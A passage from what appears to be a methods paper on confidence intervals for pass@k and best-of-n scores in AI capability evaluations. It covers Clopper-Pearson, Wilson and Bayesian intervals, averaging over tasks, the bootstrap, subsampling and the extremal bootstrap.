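A valid interval is easier to get by starting from p. The lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the p at which c or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the p at which c or fewer would. (The lower end is 0 if c = 0, and the upper end is 1 if c = n.) Call these ends L and U. The interval for pass@k is then

1 − (1 − L)^k to 1 − (1 − U)^k.

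The function 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p, so p lies between L and U exactly when pass@k lies between 1 − (1 − L)^k and 1 − (1 − U)^k. The interval for pass@k therefore has the same coverage as the interval for p, which is at least 95% for every n, k and p. Unlike the delta method, this method does not approximate the curve with a straight line. It also works when k is larger than n, where the unbiased estimate does not exist, though the interval is then often too wide to be useful.

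Suppose 1 of 20 attempts succeeds and the claim is about success within ten attempts. The unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 10/20, or 50%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the per-attempt success rate p runs from 0.13% to 24.9%, so the interval for pass@10 runs from about 1% to 94%. One success in 20 attempts is therefore very weak evidence about the next ten. The normal approximation, 50% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from −14% to 114%.

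The intervals are much more similar when k is small and c is not close to 0 or n. For Mythos Preview's pass@2, the transformed interval is 13% to 88% and the normal one is 13% to 94%.

With no successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is zero and the normal interval is again 0% to 0%. The one-sided upper limit is more useful, and its formula is simple. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and raising both sides to the power k gives

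95% upper limit on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

For n = 20 and k = 10 this is 78%, so twenty straight failures are compatible with a model that would succeed within ten attempts more than half the time.

The limit depends only on the ratio of k to n. It is 3% when k is a hundredth of n, 26% when k is a tenth of n, and 95% when k equals n. So a thousand straight failures cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, a 94% chance of at least one success in the next thousand attempts. When k/n is small, the limit is about 3k/n. For k = 1, this is the "rule of three" that medical statisticians use for side effects that have not yet been observed.

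A single success in n attempts likewise gives only a weak lower limit on the chance of success within k attempts. The one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.95^(k/n), which is 5% when k equals n. For example, after one success in a thousand attempts, the lower limit on the chance of at least one success in a thousand more is 5%, while the unbiased estimate is 100%.

### Is Clopper-Pearson too cautious?

According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), methodologists have often judged exact intervals too conservative, because their coverage tends to be noticeably above the stated level. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small n. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reach a similar conclusion for language models. In their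 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals had poor coverage (92.5% instead of 95% even with 100 questions), while Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

But the simulation drew the true success rate p evenly from 0 to 1, so its coverage figures are averages over all success rates, most of them far from zero. Dangerous capability evaluations often involve a p near zero, where the Wilson interval can have poor coverage. For 1 success in 20 attempts, its lower end is 0.89%. If the true p is 0.88%, at least one success occurs in 16% of evaluations, and the interval misses p in all of those. Its coverage is therefore 84%, both before and after the transformation to pass@10. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the same p 98.7% of the time.

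The table compares 95% two-sided intervals for pass@10 after 20 attempts. The last row uses a Bayesian method that starts from a uniform prior.

| Method | 1 success | No successes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −14% to 114% | 0% to 0% |
| Transformed Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% to 94% | 0% to 84% |
| Transformed Wilson | 8.5% to 93% | 0% to 83% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 93% | 1.2% to 83% |

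The 84% is higher than the earlier 78% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. The upper ends hardly differ, so the Clopper-Pearson guarantee barely weakens a claim that a model cannot do something. The lower ends differ more, at 1.3% for Clopper-Pearson and 8.5% for Wilson. Evaluators who want to claim that a model can do the task would have to accept the weaker statement or run more attempts.

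### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. After c successes in n attempts, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + c, b + n − c) posterior, so the prior has the same effect as adding a successes and b failures to the data. Two common defaults are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). Evaluators can take an interval for p from the posterior and transform its ends as before. A 95% credible interval contains p with 95% probability if one accepts the prior, but its coverage need not be 95% for any particular p.

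The prior hardly matters when there are plenty of successes and failures. For 60 successes in 200 attempts, the uniform prior moves the estimate of p from 30.0% to 30.2%. With no successes, the prior matters a great deal, as these results for pass@10 after 20 failures show. The Beta(1, 99) prior represents an expected success rate of about 1%.

| Prior | Average pass@10 under the posterior | One-sided 95% upper limit |
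|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 32% | 76% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 18% | 61% |
| Skeptical, Beta(1, 99) | 8% | 22% |

The same twenty failures give an upper limit from 22% to 76%, depending on the prior. Even switching between two supposedly neutral default priors changes it by 15 percentage points. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, explains that conventional "noninformative" priors pull results toward the boundary or the middle of the range, most strongly when few events have occurred.

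More attempts reduce the prior's effect on the estimate of p, but when k is large, the prior can still noticeably change the estimated chance of success within k attempts. Singh and Singh reanalyzed 10,000 attempts by a Llama model at each of 140 programming problems, 87 of which it never solved. The average chance of failing every one of 1,000 attempts was 71.3% using the raw success rates and 67.8% after smoothing them with the Jeffreys prior.

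Statisticians disagree about the best default prior. Brown and colleagues favor Jeffreys among Bayesian intervals, while Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favor the uniform prior. The uniform prior is safer for an upper limit after no successes. Its upper limit of 76% is the same as the Clopper-Pearson limit for 21 failures instead of 20. The Jeffreys limit is too low more often than it should be. If p were 10%, pass@10 would be 65%, but 12% of evaluations would have no successes and give a Jeffreys upper limit of 61%.

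However, the uniform prior favors high values of pass@k, with an average pass@10 of 91% before any testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) gives a medical example of how odd a uniform prior can be. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. Under a uniform prior, there is a 99.85% chance, before any data, that the new agent is more dangerous than the old one. After the 167 patients, the new agent's estimated risk is still about four times the old agent's.

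An informative prior avoids such results if there is good evidence for it. *Don't Pass@k* suggests using an older version of a model to build the prior for a newer one, which can make rankings settle after fewer attempts. This is risky for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluation is often meant to detect the kind of jump that would be unlikely under such a prior. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and a prior built from its failures would have wrongly predicted failure for GPT-6 Astra.

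## Averaging over a set of tasks

Most evaluations average pass@k over a set of tasks. If the average describes only those tasks, its error bar has to account only for chance variation between attempts. The error bar needs to be larger if the average is used to estimate performance on the wider kind of task they represent, because the result then also depends on which tasks were chosen.

Claims about dangerous capabilities usually need the wide reading, because breaking into a simulated network matters only as a sign of what a model could do to real ones. The narrow reading suits more limited questions, such as whether a new model does better than an old one on the same tasks. The usual formulas for the wide reading assume that the tasks are independent random draws from the wider kind of task. This is rarely true of tasks that experts wrote by hand, and running more attempts doesn't correct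 for an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Why the averaging comes last

On either reading, evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, because calculating it from the overall success rate gives too high a figure, as happened for GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population of tasks in which a model succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average success rate is 35%. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%. The correct average is 0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 99.97%, or 75%.

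The pooled calculation treats each attempt as if it were made on a newly chosen task, so a success on an easy task can make up for failures on hard ones. An attacker with one particular target can't switch to an easier task. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, the pooled calculation gives a pass@50 of 99.5%, but the true average is 10%. The pooled calculation never underestimates the average across tasks, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so its value at the average p is at least as high as its average value.

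### Two sources of error

Suppose there are T tasks, with n attempts at each. Task i has a true pass@k of θᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. The unbiased estimate for that task equals θᵢ plus an error that comes from the attempts, which averages zero and has variance vᵢ. On a fixed set of tasks the θᵢ are constants and the errors are independent, so the average has variance

Var(fixed tasks) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T².

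If the tasks are independent random draws, θᵢ varies as well. The attempt error averages zero whichever task comes up, so it is uncorrelated with θᵢ and the two variances add:

Var(wider kind of task) = (B + W) / T.

B is the variance of the true pass@k between tasks, and W is the average of vᵢ over the wider population of tasks. More attempts at each task shrink W toward zero but leave B unchanged. More tasks shrink the contribution of both to the variance of the average.

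Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this for k = 1 with a simulated evaluation of 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. They drew each task's success probability uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The observed success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073 when attempts were grouped by task. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025. The 95% intervals are 34% to 63% and 43% to 53%, respectively.

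The pooled figure is also wrong if the tasks are treated as fixed, in which case the standard error was 0.020. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would have lowered the standard error of 0.073 only to about 0.071, but adding another 20 tasks would have lowered it to about 0.052.

The number of attempts per task matters more when k is larger. With the same even spread of success probabilities and 20 attempts per task, W is 9% of the total variance for pass@1 and 28% for pass@10. Even so, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than adding attempts at existing tasks. For pass@10 with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. Doubling the attempts per task lowers it to 4.8 points, and doubling the number of tasks, which takes the same total number of attempts, lowers it to 3.7.

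To estimate the standard error for the wider kind of task, evaluators divide the standard deviation of the T per-task estimates by √T. Those estimates already include the attempt errors, so the result covers both these errors and the variation between tasks, even when n is no larger than k.

For a fixed set, they need an estimate of each vᵢ. If n is at least 2k and a task had c successes, an unbiased one is

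[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]² − C(n − c, 2k) / C(n, 2k).

This estimate is still zero for a task with no successes, but over many tasks, those with a few successes compensate. For example, with n = 20 and k = 10, a task with one success contributes 0.25, equivalent to a standard error of 50 points on that task. The compensation fails if almost no task had any success, because the total then depends on two or three lucky attempts.

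### Resampling tasks and groups

The bootstrap can do the same job for the wider kind of task:

1. Calculate pass@k for each task from all its attempts.
2. Draw T tasks at random with replacement, each with its estimate from step 1, and average the estimates.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap suits an average over independent tasks if there are enough of them. It only needs to redraw the tasks. Redrawing the attempts within each task as well counts the attempt error twice, which makes the interval too wide. It also lowers pass@k, as the plug-in estimate does. For a task with 1 success in 20 attempts, redrawing the attempts gives an average pass@10 of 40% instead of 50%.

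Redrawing only the attempts is a much worse mistake. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured its effect for AI agents that operate phone apps in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their benchmark has 15 apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending a payment, with variations in the stored data, visual theme and starting screen. They simulated evaluations with success rates and noise based on real results, then checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average success rate.

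| What the bootstrap redrew | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations (data, theme, starting screen) | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

These results are for average success, not pass@k, and the size of the problem depends on how much the scenarios differ. In another simulation, redrawing only attempts gave 60% coverage, while redrawing everything gave 100%, which suggests that the latter's intervals were wider than necessary. In a real comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary intervals showed a significant difference on three apps where the full bootstrap did not.

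D'Oro and colleagues do not redraw the apps, because they chose the 15 deliberately and do not regard them as a random sample. Their intervals therefore cover new scenarios in the same apps, but not new apps. Evaluators with five hand-built networks could also keep the networks fixed, but their claim would then apply only to those five.

Several tasks on one simulated network may all require the model to get past the same first obstacle. A model that can't do so fails all of them, much as Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower. Evaluators should then redraw whole groups of related tasks, including every attempt at each task.

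Under a standard formula, if each group has m tasks and results in the same group have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as for unrelated tasks. If r is 0.3, a hundred tasks in ten groups of ten give about as much information as 27 unrelated tasks. The number of groups also replaces T when judging whether a bootstrap is trustworthy, and ten groups are too few.

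### When there are few tasks

Many dangerous capability evaluations have only ten or twenty tasks, and both the normal approximation and the bootstrap work poorly with so few. Bowyer and colleagues found normal-approximation intervals with zero width or impossible values in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-problem mathematics contest. They also warn that a large benchmark may be a collection of small ones. For example, FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

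They mention pass@k only briefly. For a whole set of tasks, they would use a hierarchical Bayesian model, and they write that they are unsure how best to construct a corresponding frequentist interval (one with guaranteed coverage and no prior).

If the tasks are independent draws from the wider kind of task, a simple interval is valid however few tasks there are. Evaluators make k attempts at each task and count the tasks solved at least once. Each task is then a single trial whose chance of success is exactly the average pass@k for the wider kind, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies to the count. For GPT-6 Astra, which solved 9 of Irregular's 10 scenarios at least once, the interval would run from 55% to nearly 100%. Here k is the number of attempts Irregular allowed per scenario, assuming it was the same for all of them. However, this method ignores any attempts beyond k and does not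 distinguish a task solved once from one solved every time.

If no attempt at any task succeeds, exact upper limits are available for both readings. For a fixed set of tasks the limit on average pass@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/(nT)).

This is the single-task limit with the total number of attempts, nT, in place of n. Pooling the attempts is valid because, for a given average pass@k, the chance that every attempt fails is highest when all tasks are equally hard. For the wider kind of task and any k up to n, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/T), which does not depend on n.

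Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at each of ten tasks. The upper limit on its average pass@10 is 14% for those ten tasks and 26% for the wider set they were drawn from. With 200 failed attempts at each task, the first limit would fall to 1.5%, but the second would stay at 26%, because ten tasks are too few to rule out that the model reliably solves a quarter of the wider set and the evaluators happened to pick ten of the others.

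A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the data more fully, at the price of more assumptions. It treats the success probabilities as draws from a common distribution, usually a Beta(a, b), and learns a and b from all the tasks together. For any given a and b, the average pass@k for the wider kind of task is

1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

A computer can fit the model by drawing thousands of pairs of a and b from a prior and weighting each pair by the probability of the observed success counts under that pair. It then redraws pairs in proportion to their weights and calculates pass@k for each. The middle 95% of these values is the credible interval. For a fixed set of tasks, the computer instead uses each redrawn pair to draw every task's pᵢ from Beta(a + cᵢ, b + n − cᵢ), converts these draws to pass@k and averages them across tasks.

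The common distribution matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks. If evaluators give each task its own uniform prior, the estimate of average pass@10 stays at 32%, as for a single task, and the credible interval narrows to about 28% to 37%. But the exact upper limit for those tasks is 1.5%. The uniform prior raises every task's estimate by the same amount, so averaging does not cancel the error. In a hierarchical model, results from the first few dozen tasks can shift the common distribution of success probabilities close to zero.

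Bowyer and colleagues tested a model of this kind on simulated groups of related questions, which have the same structure as repeated attempts at several tasks. The Bayesian model was the only method they tried that had correct coverage at every sample size. Standard errors adjusted for the groups were too small when data were scarce. But the comparison favored the Bayesian model because it used the same distributions that had generated the data, which guaranteed correct coverage on average. With other distributions, Bayesian coverage across their experiments was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation.

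AISI has released HiBayES, a software package for such models, designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It extends the approach to several levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. These models estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so evaluators who want pass@k still have to convert each task's success probability to pass@k before averaging. For large k, the result also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of these probabilities near zero, and a few dozen attempts per task provide little evidence about that shape.

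### Should average success replace pass@k?

*Don't Pass@k* proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success probability. With a uniform prior for each question, the estimate for a question with c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the score is the average over questions. The score always ranks models in the same order as their plain success rates. Its credible interval treats the questions as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The paper advises evaluators not to name a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

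The argument for the change is that pass@k makes rankings unstable. The paper's experiment used 11 models, four sets of competition problems and 80 attempts per problem. It measured how many attempts each method needed before its ranking matched a reference ranking and stayed there. On the HMMT contest, the Bayesian score needed 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. Close comparisons took many attempts even with the Bayesian score. In a simulation, it needed about 200 attempts per question to separate two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions.

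However, the reference ranking was the order of the models' average success after all 80 attempts. The proposed score estimates that same average, whereas pass@k estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The experiment therefore shows that the proposed score recovers a ranking by average success in fewer attempts than pass@k does, but not that average success is the right measure of a threat in which the attacker can try many times.

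The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The first has the higher average success rate, 50% compared with 5%. Within 100 independent attempts per task, however, the first still solves half the tasks, while the second is expected to solve 99.4% of them.

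Real models show milder versions of this. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* compares ways of generating text with the same language model, LLaDA-8B. On a mathematics benchmark, one method solved 34.9% of problems in a single attempt and 46.5% within 16, while another solved 25.1% in a single attempt and 63.0% within 16. Milletarì and Kundu found that extra training raised a Qwen model's average success in all five of their business settings, by 4 to 15 points. By five attempts, the difference between the trained and untrained versions was no longer statistically significant, and by 20 it had almost disappeared.

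D'Oro and colleagues object to pass@k for a different reason. A user cares about a single attempt, because a computer-use agent that fails may already have sent the wrong payment. They built a script that replays the recorded actions of a successful attempt without looking at the screen. They prove that if the software always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the script's expected success rate equals the pass@k of the agent it copies. On the OSWorld benchmark, the script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the frontier model whose actions it replayed. This is a good reason to distrust pass@k for an ordinary product, but a reason to report it for a dangerous capability, because someone who needs only one success may be able to reuse it.

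Pass@k estimates are still unstable, and the remedy is to report an interval that reflects their uncertainty. The software released with *Don't Pass@k* can calculate credible intervals for both pass@k and average success.

### Testing the rule that n should be two to four times k

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* followed its own rule by making 32 attempts per problem for k up to 16 with one model, and 128 for k up to 32 with another. The rule's lower end of 2k attempts is mathematically justified because the variance of a pass@k estimate depends on (1 − p)^(2k), which has no unbiased estimate from fewer than 2k attempts. With at least k but fewer than 2k attempts, evaluators can estimate pass@k on a fixed task without bias, but not the variance of that estimate.

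The worst-case margins under this rule are small for a benchmark of 974 problems and very large for a single task. Most capability evaluations fall in between. For a fixed set of tasks, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For the wider kind of task, the worst case is that the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Attempts then add no error, so the margin is the same for every n. The table gives worst-case 95% margins for large k, in percentage points.

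| Number of tasks | Fixed tasks, n = 2k | Fixed tasks, n = 4k | Wider kind of task, any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±20 | ±14 | ±31 |
| 100 | ±6.4 | ±4.3 | ±9.8 |
| 974 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |

With ten tasks, the rule leaves a margin of up to 20 points even on the narrow reading, and the normal approximation used to calculate that margin is doubtful. On the wide reading, evaluators who can already make k attempts per task will usually gain more by writing new tasks than by raising n to 4k.

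## Subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap for a best score

The exact intervals for pass/fail tasks rely on the binomial distribution, but completion times and graded scores have no such known distribution. Evaluators therefore have to use the attempts themselves to estimate an error bar for the fastest or highest result a setup could produce. The ordinary bootstrap fails at this because about 63% of its resamples contain the best attempt and so give the same best result. Using resamples much smaller than n, the number of attempts, largely removes that problem.

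A resample of m different attempts out of n includes the best one with probability m/n, which is 10% for m = 10 and n = 100. In the other 90% of resamples, the best score falls below M, the best score of all n attempts, much as M falls below the unknown ceiling. Evaluators can therefore use M in place of the ceiling, measure how far the best of m attempts usually falls below it, and convert that shortfall into an estimate of how far M falls below the real ceiling.

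Horowitz explains that subsampling works because m different attempts picked at random from n independent ones are a real random sample from the true distribution, unlike an ordinary resample. Evaluators therefore already have many samples of size m, even though they cannot get many fresh samples of size n.

### The two procedures

Subsampling draws without replacement:

1. Record M, the best of the n scores.
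2. Choose a resample size m much smaller than n, and draw m different attempts at random.
3. Find the best score among the m and subtract it from M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and let D be the 95th percentile of these shortfalls.
5. Convert D from m attempts to n, and add the result to M to get a 95% upper limit on the ceiling.

The m-out-of-n bootstrap differs from subsampling only in step 2, where it puts each attempt back before drawing the next. For a maximum, the two methods give nearly the same answer, and neither needs simulation. A resample contains none of the top j scores with probability C(n − j, m)/C(n, m) without replacement and (1 − j/n)^m with replacement, so D follows directly from the sorted scores.

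Step 5 needs a scaling rate, τₙ, which describes how fast the gap between M and the ceiling shrinks as attempts are added. For scores spread evenly up to a ceiling, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so τₙ = n. The usual formula, which Dalitz and Lögler implement in their software, adds D × τₘ/τₙ to M.

This addition is slightly too small, because D measures shortfalls from M and not from the ceiling. If G is the gap between M and the ceiling, the best of m attempts falls D + G below the ceiling. Scaling that to n attempts gives G = (D + G) × τₘ/τₙ, and solving for G gives

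upper limit = M + D × τₘ/(τₙ − τₘ).

Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, include a correction of this kind in their general result. Their formula has a plus sign in the denominator where the algebra requires a minus, and using the plus would make the limit worse than omitting the correction.

According to *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions* (Politis and Romano, 1994), subsampling essentially needs only that the statistic, suitably scaled, has a limiting distribution. The resample size m must grow without bound as n does, while m/n goes to zero. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws with replacement, which needs an extra condition. Bickel and colleagues show that it works if about √m repeated observations in a resample barely change the statistic, which is true of a maximum.

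The two conditions on m limit different errors. If m is too small, the best of m attempts may behave differently from the best of n, even after scaling. If m is too large, the subsamples overlap heavily and provide little separate information, since n attempts can form only n/m non-overlapping groups. Bickel and colleagues put the resulting random error on the order of √(m/n). For the endpoint of a distribution with a reasonably smooth density, the best compromise is an m proportional to the cube root of n. The error then shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many attempts.

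### An example with 100 attempts

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 100, which the evaluators don't know, and they run 100 attempts and use m = 10. A subsample misses all of the top 24 scores 5.5% of the time and all of the top 25 scores 4.8% of the time, so D is the distance between the best score and the 25th best. If those scores are 99 and 75, D is 24 points. The usual formula adds a tenth of D to the best score, which gives an upper limit of 101.4, and the corrected formula adds a ninth, which gives 101.7. If the evaluators knew the scores were evenly spread from zero, they could calculate an exact limit of 102.0.

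On average, the three methods add about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 points, so both subsampling limits are somewhat too low. The 24 scores above the 25th best are distributed uniformly at random between it and the ceiling. The corrected limit falls below the ceiling only if all 24 lie in the lower nine tenths of that range, which has probability 0.9²⁴, or 8%. Its coverage is therefore 92%, and the same reasoning gives 90% for the usual formula.

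The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% upper limits for evenly spread scores, with m close to √n. The ordinary bootstrap in the table is the "basic" version, because the percentile version never covers the ceiling.

| Attempts (n) | Resample size (m) | Ordinary bootstrap | Subsampling, usual formula | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 75% | 73% | 83% |
| 20 | 4 | 75% | 81% | 87% |
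| 100 | 10 | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 75% | 93.5% | 94% |

More attempts help subsampling but not the ordinary bootstrap. Bickel and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated limits for the lowest possible value of a distribution, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. The limits were meant to have 90% coverage, but the ordinary bootstrap's had 75% with 50, 100 and 400 observations. With 100 observations, m = 40 gave 82% and m = 16 gave 87%. With 400 observations, m = 80 gave 86%. They also tried to improve the limits by extrapolating from two resample sizes, which works well for averages, but here it mostly lowered the coverage.

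### The scaling rate depends on the shape of the tail

These figures assume that the evaluators know the scaling rate τₙ, which depends on how common scores are just below the ceiling. Doukhan, Prohl and Robert (2018), in *Subsampling weakly dependent times series and application to extremes*, divide the gap by the distance from the ceiling to the score that one attempt in n exceeds. If the chance of scoring within g of the ceiling is proportional to g^a, that distance is proportional to n^(−1/a), so τₙ = n^(1/a).

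For evenly spread scores, a is 1. If the density of scores falls linearly to zero at the ceiling, a is 2 and τₙ is √n. This second shape is at least as plausible for a hard task. With 100 attempts and m = 10, the addition to M should then be 46% of D, not 11%. Evaluators who wrongly used τₙ = n would get 95% limits that cover the ceiling only 21% of the time. With the right rate and the corrected formula, coverage is again 92%.

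Evaluators can try to estimate the rate from the data. Dalitz and Lögler implement a method that computes the variance of the subsample maximum for several values of m and plots its logarithm against log m. If τₙ = n^β, the points should lie near a line with slope −2β. However, they found no set of m values that worked equally well in all their examples, and they advise users who know the correct rate to supply it.

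The twelve Zero Energy runs by GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate how little we can learn about a limit of this kind from a small evaluation. The fastest run took 5.3 hours and the median was 15.4. With m = 3, D is the distance between the fastest run and the seventh-fastest, which is at least 10.1 hours because the seventh-fastest run is slower than the median. If a is 1, the corrected formula subtracts a third of D, and the lower limit on the fastest possible time is 1.9 hours or less. If a is 2, the formula subtracts all of D, and the limit is below −4 hours. Twelve runs are too few to determine which value of a is right, and a limit that depends on the slower half of the runs is a poor guide to the fastest possible time.

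Some scores, such as profit in a simulated business, have no ceiling. The best of n attempts then keeps rising with n, and an upper limit on the highest possible score would be meaningless. Evaluators can still ask about the best of k attempts for a stated k.

Coarse scores cause a different failure. Suppose a cyber range is scored in whole steps, and a model can reach step 25 at most, which it does in 2% of attempts. In 87% of evaluations with 100 attempts, the best observed score is exactly 25. The gap between the best observed score and the model's maximum is then zero, and no scaling rate gives it a useful limiting distribution. In the other 13%, the best score is 24 or less. With m = 10 and τₙ = n, the corrected formula adds a ninth of D, so the estimate reaches the next whole step only if the best score is at least nine steps above the 25th best. For such data, it is better to estimate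 how often the model reaches each step, since this is a pass/fail rate with an exact interval.

If several attempts have already reached the top of the scale, the ceiling is known and needs no interval.

### Choosing the resample size

The theory allows a wide choice of m for any given n. When n is 100, for example, the cube-root rule gives an m of about 5 and the square-root rule gives 10, and both rules meet the conditions. Dalitz and Lögler use √n in their example code, but there are also several rules that choose m from the data.

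Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, study a rule for choosing m and apply it to confidence bounds for extremes. Its premise is that the scaled distribution of shortfalls should hardly change with m when m is in a suitable range. As Dalitz and Lögler describe it, the rule tries a series of sizes, each about three quarters of the one before. For 100 attempts these are 100, 75, 57, 43, 32, 24, 18, 14, 11, 8 and so on. For each pair of neighboring sizes, the rule finds the largest difference between the cumulative probabilities of their scaled distributions. It then selects the size where this difference is smallest.

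One alternative rule for choosing m compares the bootstrap distribution at each m with the one at m/2. Another calculates the interval for many values of m and picks m from the range where the endpoints change least. Dalitz and Lögler tested the m/2 comparison on the maximum of 200 evenly spread values and found that the distances between distributions varied a lot from one random set of resamples to the next. Averaging five sets helped only somewhat. For a maximum, evaluators can avoid this noise by calculating the resampling probabilities exactly.

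All these rules for choosing m compare scaled distributions or scaled intervals, so a wrong rate can also lead to a poor m. Evaluators should fix the rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they can try several sizes and keep the one that gives the limit they prefer.

### Rare breakthroughs

Even the right rate and a good rule for m guarantee only that, for any one distribution of scores, coverage approaches 95% as the number of attempts, n, grows. The n needed may differ between distributions, and evaluators don't know which distribution they have. A stronger, "uniform" guarantee would give a single n large enough for every distribution under consideration.

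Romano and Shaikh work out when subsampling has this stronger property, uniform coverage. The difference between the scaled statistic's distribution for m attempts and its distribution for n must go to zero, even for the score distribution under consideration where that difference is largest. For an upper limit on a ceiling, the condition only needs to rule out a larger scaled gap with n attempts than with m. They also prove that if the condition fails, uniform coverage fails at some confidence level.

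The condition fails when breakthroughs are rare. Suppose that 99% of attempts get stuck at an obstacle, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 50, while 1% get past it, with scores spread evenly between 50 and 100. A hundred attempts include at least one breakthrough 63% of the time, but ten attempts do so only 10% of the time, so the best of ten poorly predicts the best of a hundred. In the 37% of evaluations with no breakthrough, the best score is close to 50 and the corrected upper limit is about 51, although the true ceiling is 100. A single breakthrough usually doesn't raise the limit to 100 either, because its score is likely to be well below that. Overall, the nominal 95% limit covers the ceiling only about 12% of the time.

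Enough attempts would solve this, but each subsample must be large enough to contain several breakthroughs. For a 1% breakthrough rate, m would have to be several hundred and n many times larger. Whatever n evaluators choose, a breakthrough rate of about 1 in n would cause the same failure. Romano and Shaikh note that for a sufficiently broad class of distributions, an informative interval with uniform coverage may not exist. The ceiling is such a case unless evaluators can rule out rare high scores, and dangerous capability evaluations are often meant to find out whether such scores occur.

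### The extremal bootstrap

Another approach, from Chernozhukov and colleagues, avoids the unknown scaling constant by dividing the error in an extreme quantile by the distance between two of the top observed scores. They explain that the constant generally cannot be estimated consistently, meaning that more data would not reliably bring the estimate closer to the truth.

Suppose the target is the score that h out of n attempts should exceed on average, and the estimate is the h-th highest score. Pick a larger whole number l. The error divided by the distance between the h-th and l-th highest scores then approximately follows the distribution of

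(Γ_h^(−ξ) − h^(−ξ)) / (Γ_l^(−ξ) − Γ_h^(−ξ)).

Here Γ_h is the sum of h independent random numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and Γ_l adds another l − h of them to the same sum. The only unknown is the tail index ξ, which is −1/a for a score with a ceiling. The extremal bootstrap simulates samples from a simple distribution with the estimated tail index, instead of redrawing the observed scores, and calculates the same ratio in each sample.

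This approach can target a best-of-k score directly. About three of 100 attempts should exceed the median best-of-20 score. That is too few for a normal approximation, but the extremal approximation is designed for this case.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a ceiling. In the earlier example, the best score is 99 and the 25th-best is 75. If scores are evenly spread, the limit should exceed the best score by 13.3% of the distance between those two scores, which puts it at 102.2. Corrected subsampling puts it at 101.7. The extremal bootstrap's coverage is 95% instead of 92% because it allows for chance variation in the distance between the top scores, which subsampling treats as known. But if a is 2 instead of 1, the limit becomes 111.5. The extremal bootstrap therefore uses a known tail shape better than subsampling does, but it depends just as heavily on evaluators knowing that shape.

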